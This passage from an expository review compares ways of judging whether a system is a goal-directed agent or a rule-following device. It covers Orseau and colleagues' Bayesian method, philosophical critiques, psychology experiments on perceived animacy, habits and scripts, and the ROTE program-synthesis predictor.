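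The 2018 method assumes that the boundary between a system and its surroundings has already been chosen. Abel and colleagues cite Niels Bohr's example of a person with a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. The source of an action depends on which causal variables the observer includes. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar effect in a learning program with an actor that selects actions and a critic that predicts their reward. If the model includes the critic's advice, their procedure finds two agents, one that follows the advice and one that tries to predict accurately. A coarser model of the same program contains a single agent that seeks reward.

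Abel and colleagues discuss goals using the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees. An observer can call this its goal, just as an observer can say that a rock's goal is to convince everyone that it is a rock, so some further principle has to determine which goals are meaningful. Identifying adaptation also requires choosing what counts as adaptive. One observer may count a fixed policy because it responds to different inputs with different actions, while another may require the policy itself to change, as in the mouse experiment.

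Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which is the weakest part of their argument. A choice can be necessary without being arbitrary, since some choices may lead to better predictions than others. They themselves suggest that frames could be selected by predictive power. The Bayesian comparison could then help choose among lists of goals, although it would still need priors over those lists. Their argument is also purely philosophical so far, as they leave a mathematical definition of a reference frame and a formal proof of their claim to future work.

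Rajcic and Søgaard are more skeptical in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025). They argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and that attempts to do so measure how well a formal model fits a system. Several of their examples target a measure that MacDermott and colleagues proposed in 2024. In one, a mouse wanders through a maze that contains no cheese. Since no route leads to cheese, every route is equally good, and wandering looks the same as searching. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Whether the mouse counts as pursuing the black hole depends on how the observer models its choices.

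These two examples don't seriously threaten the 2018 method, because a goal for which all actions are equally good predicts no better than chance. A maze with two mice competing for the same cheese is harder, because each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and that depends on what the other expects the first to do. Methods for solving such games exist, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The gridworld avoids this problem because nothing else in it makes decisions.

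Their most general objection concerns how finely to describe a goal. A tennis player may want to win, to win by a certain margin, or to win within a certain time. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to eat. An observer can separate some of these goals with further experiments, but can always think of finer distinctions.

This also affects the Bayesian calculation. Suppose the observer in the corridor lists the balloon ahead twice, once as "the blue balloon" and once as "the balloon at the end of the corridor". If all five goals now have equal weight, the odds for agency after ten moves rise from 6.5 to 10.4, although the two descriptions predict the same moves. The observer can prevent this by dividing the original weight between the two descriptions, but then has to decide which descriptions are versions of the same goal.

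Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside a system would show whether it is an agent. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to identify the task from a network's weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. This result is limited because networks that do the same thing can have very different weights. Xu and Rivera's classifiers, which used a language model's internal activations instead, could distinguish between two kinds of training. Rajcic and Søgaard would rather simulate systems in realistic surroundings and study features such as persistence, without first attributing goals to the systems.

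Rajcic and Søgaard agree with Orseau and colleagues on more than their conclusion suggests. Orseau and colleagues call their 2018 result a subjective probability, and Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state their assumptions. They disagree about whether the result tells us anything about the system itself. If an observer reports a probability of 0.87 along with the four goals, the 24 contexts and the priors, anyone can check that the agent mixture predicted the triangle's moves better than the device mixture did, which is a fact about the triangle as well as the model. But outside a maze, the observer may be unable to list goals that others would accept, and Rajcic and Søgaard's objection is then much harder to answer.

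## How people and prediction programs choose between goals and rules

Orseau and colleagues did not ask people to rate their trajectories, and nobody appears to have compared P(agent) with people's judgments since. The nearest evidence comes from psychological studies of how people recognize goals in moving shapes and when they expect others to act from habit. Computer scientists have also built programs that predict behavior from goals or from rules, which allows a rough comparison without human observers.

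### Goals in moving shapes

In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people an animated film in which two triangles and a disk moved in and around a rectangle. *Perceiving animacy from kinematics* (Parovel, 2023) reports that viewers called the shapes aggressive, shy or brave and told very consistent stories about them.

Later experiments tested which features of motion create this impression. Torabian and Grossman (2023), in *When shapes are more than shapes*, report that a shape tends to look alive if it starts moving, changes speed or turns without anything touching it. A shape that moves steadily in one direction, or turns only when something hits it, usually doesn't. Patrice Tremoulet and Jacob Feldman showed that even a single shape on a blank background can look alive. A short line that changed direction looked more alive if it also rotated to point along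 its new path.

By these standards, the gridworld's triangle would probably look alive even when it circles or follows walls, although the calculation classified it as a device in both cases. Saying that something looks alive is therefore a weaker claim than saying that a goal best explains its behavior.

People also infer goals they can't see. Parovel notes that viewers often described a lone shape as heading for something off the screen. A Bayesian observer who allowed for such goals would have to consider many more possibilities than the gridworld's four balloons, so the agent explanation would incur a larger Occam penalty. These experiments don't show whether people likewise become less confident that the shape is an agent when they allow for more goals.

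Experiments on chasing show that people can miss a goal even when there is plenty of evidence for it. Viewers watched one shape (the "wolf") pursue another (the "sheep") among other moving shapes. The experimenters varied how far the wolf's heading could stray from the direct line to the sheep. When it could stray by more than 30 degrees, viewers no longer noticed the chase.

Suppose the wolf picks each heading at random within 60 degrees on either side of the direct line. Each heading is then three times as likely if the wolf is chasing the sheep as if it is moving at random, and ten headings favor chasing by about 59,000 to 1. A Bayesian observer would find this wolf quickly. People probably miss it because they can't track these odds for every pair of shapes at once. In Gao, Baker and colleagues' model (*The Cognitive Architecture of Perceived Animacy*), vision first searches the whole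 display for movements that look goal-directed, and the viewer only then selects candidates and works out what they intend.

People also see goals that the movements don't support. When arrows moved at random but always pointed at the same target, viewers saw them as wolves chasing a sheep. The rule "always face the target" predicts this behavior well, while the goal "catch the target" wrongly predicts that the arrows will get closer, so an observer who scored both explanations would favor the rule.

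### Inferring which goal

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compared human judgments with inverse planning in mazes much like the gridworld. Sixteen people watched a dot move through a grid 17 squares wide and nine high, with three possible goals (A, B and C) and a wall that had a gap in some versions. Each animation stopped before the dot reached a goal, and participants rated how likely each goal was. The dot left a trail, so they didn't have to remember its path.

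Baker and colleagues compared these ratings with the predictions of four models.

| Model | What the observer assumes |
|---|---|
| Fixed goal | The dot keeps one goal until it reaches it |
| Changing goal | The dot may change its goal after any move |
| Subgoal | The dot may visit one other place on the way to its goal |
| Last move | The goal is probably whatever the dot has just moved toward |

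The three planning models use Boltzmann noise. Mathematically, the last-move model is the changing-goal model with a goal change allowed after every single move.

The changing-goal model matched people's judgments best in this experiment. When the wall was solid, the shortest routes to A and B both led around it at first, and people considered the two goals about equally likely. Once the dot had moved one step past the wall, people could tell which goal it was heading for. When the wall had a gap, people rated B less likely much earlier, because a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap. They took into account a route that the dot could have taken but didn't, as inverse planning requires.

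With the best-fitting settings, the dot has a surprisingly high probability, 0.25, of changing its goal after each move. A dot that makes 20 moves has 19 opportunities to change its goal, so the probability that it never does is 0.75^19, or about 1 in 240. Under Orseau and colleagues' switching prior, that probability would be 1 in 20. The participants therefore seem to have given early moves less weight than they would have under that prior, at least on these short paths.

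These results support the way the 2018 method compares goals within the agent class. They don't show how people choose between agents and devices, because the instructions told participants that they were watching intelligent aliens, each moving toward a goal. None of the four models allows the dot to follow a rule such as "keep close to the wall". Baker and colleagues mention that their method could be extended to judge whether something is an intentional agent at all. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) presents a later model that uses someone's movements to infer what they want, believe and can see, but it still assumes that they have a mind.

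*Mental inference* comes closer to the 2018 paper's question because it treats recognizing different kinds of mind, such as a baby's or a pet's, as Bayesian model selection. Participants watched short videos in the style of Heider and Simmel and judged what the moving figure could represent in its mind. They were accurate after only a few seconds. Both papers compare whole classes of explanation, but these participants judged what a mind contained rather than whether a rule would explain the movement better.

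### When the old route is no longer the best

Moving the balloon made the agent and device explanations predict different moves. Developmental psychologists have used similar changes to test whether infants expect a shape to pursue a goal or follow a rule. In an experiment by György Gergely and colleagues, a shape repeatedly went around a barrier to reach another shape. The experimenters then removed the barrier. A rule learned from the earlier trials predicts the same detour, while a goal predicts a straight path. Infants aged six to twelve months expect the straight path in displays like these.

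*Children and adults can suspend core principles about objects and agents* applies a similar test to older observers. A character takes the same object from a pair three times, and then the two objects switch places. The character should go to the object's new place if it wants that object, but should take the other object if it follows the rule "go to that side".

Before the objects swap places, the goal and rule explanations predict the same choices. If both have an unknown error rate with a flat prior, each gives its predicted choice a probability of 4/5 on the fourth trial. Seeing the character go to the old place therefore multiplies the odds for the rule by four. If we treat each set of trials separately, two such observations multiply the odds by 16, enough to overcome prior odds of 10 to 1 in favor of a goal. This fits the finding that children and adults could set aside their usual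 expectations after a little counterevidence.

Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016), in *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, gave adults the same choice in a more familiar setting. The 264 participants saw a map and predicted which way someone would travel between work and home. The traveler took the shorter of two routes either twice or eight times, and then a new shortcut opened.

| | After 2 trips | After 8 trips |
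|---|---|---|
| Participants who expected the shortcut | 94% | 86% |
| Participants who mentioned habit when explaining why the traveler didn't take it | 43% | 57% |

Most people expected the traveler to plan, although they were somewhat less likely to expect this after more repetitions. Few predicted that the traveler would ignore the shortcut, but people readily mentioned habit once they learned that this had happened.

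Their expectations may have been too optimistic. Gershman and colleagues cite a study of virtual mazes in which, after nine repetitions, most participants overlooked half of the shortcuts that became available. The settings differ, so the comparison with the commuter is inexact, but it suggests that people underestimate how often others stick to a familiar route.

In a second study, 51 participants read about a commuter named Bob, who might miss a new shortcut if he had formed a habit. They estimated how likely he was to take the shortcut after 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 100 days of commuting. On average, they gave the old route a probability of about 0.3 after five days. That probability was still below 0.5 after 20 days and then leveled off at about 0.5.

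We can use these figures to estimate how strongly people favored planning. Suppose an observer considers only the goal "get home quickly" and the rule "take the usual route", both with an unknown error rate. The first five trips fit both equally well, so the odds between them don't change. When the shortcut opens, the goal gives it a probability of 6/7, while the rule gives the usual route a probability of 6/7. If p is the prior probability of the rule, the probability that Bob takes the usual route is

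p × 6/7 + (1 − p) × 1/7

This equals 0.3 when p is 0.22, so the participants answered as if they favored planning by about 3.5 to 1. An observer with the 2018 paper's even prior would have given the usual route a probability of 0.5.

But this simple observer's predictions don't match the participants' later answers. If p stays at 0.22, the probability of the usual route falls to about 0.23 after 100 days, because the predictions of both explanations become more certain, but the participants' estimates went up. They seem to have believed that repetition made Bob's behavior more habitual, which is different from learning that he had been following a rule all along.

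The wording also mattered. In a third study, which did not mention habit, the 33 participants showed no reliable increase with repetition. Gershman and colleagues conclude that people understand how repetition affects habits but may not think of habits spontaneously when they predict a route.

### Habits and devices

In the research behind these studies, a habit is a tendency to repeat actions that led to rewards in the past, without working out their consequences again. A planner uses a model of the world and can change its actions as soon as the model changes. Christopher Adams demonstrated the difference with rats that had learned to press a lever for food. He removed the lever and made the food unattractive by pairing it with illness. When the lever returned, rats with moderate training stopped pressing it, but rats with extensive training continued.

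A habit is a device in Orseau and colleagues' general sense, because a device may react to the whole history, including past rewards. But most devices aren't habits. A falling stone follows a rule without having learned anything, and the gridworld's tables don't record whether an action was ever useful. Bob's habit also started as a sensible plan, since his usual route was the shortest until the shortcut opened.

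The gridworld's device mixture assigns a higher probability to an action each time the triangle repeats it. The probability rises because the observer has learned more about the triangle, not because the triangle has formed a habit. The 2018 method cannot represent habit formation because it has no hypotheses in which a system starts as a planner and becomes more likely to follow a rule as it repeats an action.

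People expect habits much more readily in some situations than in others. In another experiment by Gershman and colleagues, a new employee learns that his office doorknob sticks if he turns it counterclockwise. Participants predicted which way he would turn it on a scale from 0 (definitely counterclockwise) to 100 (definitely clockwise).

| Doorknobs at his home | Other information | Average prediction |
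|---|---|---|
| turn clockwise | none | 83 |
| turn counterclockwise | none | 41 |
| turn counterclockwise | he acts immediately | 33 |
| turn counterclockwise | he hesitates first | 64 |

If a man was used to turning doorknobs counterclockwise, people leaned toward predicting the mistake, even though he knew about the problem. If he hesitated, they expected him to get it right. The weight participants gave to planning versus habit therefore depended on the kind of action and how quickly it happened. To imitate people, an observer would need a prior that takes these clues into account, rather than a prior of one half for everything.

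The choice of explanation affected moral judgments as well as predictions of behavior. When the employee turned the knob the wrong way and trapped a coworker, participants blamed him less if his doorknobs at home turned that way.

### Recognizing a script

People often judge that someone they are talking to is acting automatically. In *The Detection of Automatic Behavior in Other People*, Ullman and Bass (2024) asked 2,962 people in the United States what share of their interactions in the past week had involved automatic or scripted behavior by the other person. The average answer was about 45 percent, but few answers were near it, with one group clustered around 30 percent and another around 70 percent. Many examples involved cashiers and telephone agents, but some involved spouses looking at their phones.

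This figure is much higher than we might expect from the commuter studies, in which most people predicted planning. The survey relied on memory and defined automatic behavior broadly, but it suggests that people consider rule-following common in conversation, while they usually expect planning in navigation.

In a second study, people watched 90 short YouTube clips from sources such as advertisements, news programs and lectures. Some rated how automatic the speaker seemed, and others rated qualities such as how likable or informative the speaker was. Ullman and Bass repeatedly split the raters into two random halves and correlated the halves' average ratings of the clips. For automaticity, the correlation was 0.94.

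Viewers' average impressions were stable, but individual viewers agreed much less. About 100 people rated each clip for automaticity. When the ratings were split into halves of about 50 per clip, the two sets of averages had a correlation of 0.94. By the standard formula for averaged ratings, this implies a correlation of only about 0.23 between two individual viewers. The study measured impressions rather than accuracy, since it didn't establish which speakers were following a script.

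Ullman and Bass suggest that people first classify someone as scripted or reflective, and think about the person's goals and beliefs only if they seem reflective. People could base this classification on clues such as tone of voice, eye contact or a lack of "uhs" and "ums", and on what they know about the situation. This would save a lot of effort, because someone who recognizes a cashier's script can skip the planning, while the Bayesian observer has to calculate the predictions of both classes before comparing them.

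Ullman and Bass's data don't show that people first classify what they see as an agent or a device. Ullman and Bass note that people may instead understand scripts through the same mental processes they use for goals, or draw on their own habits to understand other people's. If people classify first, their judgments should depend on superficial clues even when a goal would predict the behavior better. Nobody has yet tested whether judgments follow these clues or the likelihoods of the two explanations.

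One could object that a barista who asks "do you want milk with that?" also wants to do the job well. Ullman and Bass answer that this intention is an additional assumption, so whoever proposes it should show that it is needed. In the Bayesian comparison, it would be needed only if it improved the predictions. If the script alone predicts the question, adding the intention leaves the likelihood unchanged, as with Dennett's lectern. The intention would help predict the barista's behavior if the milk ran out and the barista offered something else.

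### Programs that write short programs

Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, cite this work on automatic behavior as a reason to predict people from routines instead of beliefs and desires. Their method, ROTE, describes each routine as a short computer program:

1. A language model reads a record of the system's behavior and writes about 30 Python programs that might reproduce it.
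2. ROTE runs the programs on the same observations. If a program predicts an action, that action gets a probability of 1 − ε, and the other actions share ε equally.
3. Bayes' rule weights each program by how well it predicted the record and by a prior, which is the probability the language model gave to the program's text.
4. The programs vote on the next action, with votes proportional to their weights. ROTE also replaces programs that hardly fit the record.

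When one action is optimal, the error model is the same as the one used by Orseau and colleagues. With six possible actions and an error rate of 0.1, each additional correct prediction multiplies a program's weight by 0.9/0.02, or 45. A program that predicts a few more moves correctly than the others therefore soon has almost all the weight.

Jha and colleagues tested ROTE on ten hand-programmed behaviors in a gridworld with walls and colored blocks. One character moves left until it hits a wall, then right until it hits a wall, and repeats. Another finds the shortest path to a green block, picks up the block and carries it toward a corner. They also tested ROTE in a household simulator, where a robot controlled by a language model does chores such as tidying up toys. ROTE had to predict which of 19 tools, or high-level actions, the robot would use next.

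The table compares ROTE with a language model that predicted actions directly and with AutoToM, which infers goals and beliefs. It shows each method's best accuracy across three language models. In the gridworld, the methods had to predict a series of about ten future moves. The last column shows the accuracy of choosing at random.

| Behavior | ROTE | Language model alone | AutoToM | Random choice |
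|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmed characters in the gridworld | 52% | 34% | 20% | 17% |
| People in the gridworld | 33% | 18% | 16% | 17% |
| Robot in the household | 54% | 33% | 5% | 5% |

ROTE also outperformed a neural network trained to imitate the recorded behavior. Unlike a table keyed to positions in one maze, its programs could predict a character's moves in a new maze without further adjustment, although less accurately than in the original one.

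These results don't clearly show that rules predict better than goals, because AutoToM was hardly better than random choice in any of the three settings. With two of the three language models, its accuracy in the gridworld and the household was exactly zero, which is worse than guessing. This suggests that the method often failed to produce a usable prediction, rather than that goals were misleading. The language models were also small, with 8 to 16 billion parameters, whereas Zhang and colleagues had used GPT-4o for their main results. A planner designed for the gridworld, like the one in the 2018 paper, would have been harder to beat.

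Ten participants acted out the ten routines from descriptions, without seeing the code. Another 25 people watched the first 20 steps of a performance and predicted the next five actions. Jha and colleagues report that ROTE predicted the next action about as accurately as these people did. A further study found no significant difference between ROTE and people in predicting the programmed characters, but it had too few participants to show that they were equally good. The people had also seen three other examples of each character's behavior, which ROTE had not.

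Results varied by task in ways the averages don't show. ROTE did better than people on some repetitive routines, such as "move up if possible, otherwise down". People did much better than ROTE on tasks with a clear goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner, but also on a clockwise patrol. The results on goal tasks fit the idea that people are especially good at predicting behavior from goals, but that doesn't explain their advantage on the patrol.

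### Accuracy and the probability of agency

ROTE's success is not evidence that the observed systems were devices. Programs produced all the behavior of the ten gridworld characters, which gave an advantage to a method that looks for programs. Three of these characters searched for shortest or minimum-weight paths. One of them, which carries green blocks to a corner, has a goal and a planner, so Orseau and colleagues would call a good description of it an agent. ROTE can write the same description as a Python program, just as the universal device class can include a device with a planner hidden inside it.

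The household results have the same ambiguity. The robot was pursuing tasks, and a ROTE program can keep track of which toys it has already put away. Jha and colleagues suggest that goal-based methods might suit such behavior better than strict routines, because forcing the programs into a fixed set of states reduced accuracy. The evidence is mixed, since accuracy fell from 54 to 44 percent with one language model but rose from 44 to 51 percent with another.

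Accuracy also differs from the likelihood used in Bayes' rule. It measures how often the action a method rated most probable was correct, regardless of how high that probability was. Suppose one method gives the correct action a probability of 0.4 on each of ten moves, and every other action a lower probability. Its accuracy is 100 percent and its likelihood is 0.4^10, or about 0.0001. A second method gives the correct action a probability of 0.95 on nine moves and 0.01 on the tenth. Its accuracy is 90 percent, but its likelihood is about 0.006, roughly 60 times higher than the first method's.

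Adding up the likelihoods that ROTE calculates for each program would overstate the evidence for the device class. ROTE, like AutoToM, uses the observed behavior to pick its hypotheses, which avoids most of the Occam penalty. The prior weights also come from a language model that was given the same record, so the evidence counts twice. Asking the language model for short programs only partly makes up for the missing penalty.

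An observer could come closer to the 2018 comparison by having the language model write its programs from a description of the maze alone. The observer would then sort the programs into goal-seeking programs and rules, and fix their weights, before calculating how well each group predicted the behavior. The sorting would be difficult. One of the ten characters visits a green, a blue and a purple block in turn, always stepping to a cell closer to the next block. On an open floor, this simple rule produces a shortest path to each block, so the same code could go in either group.
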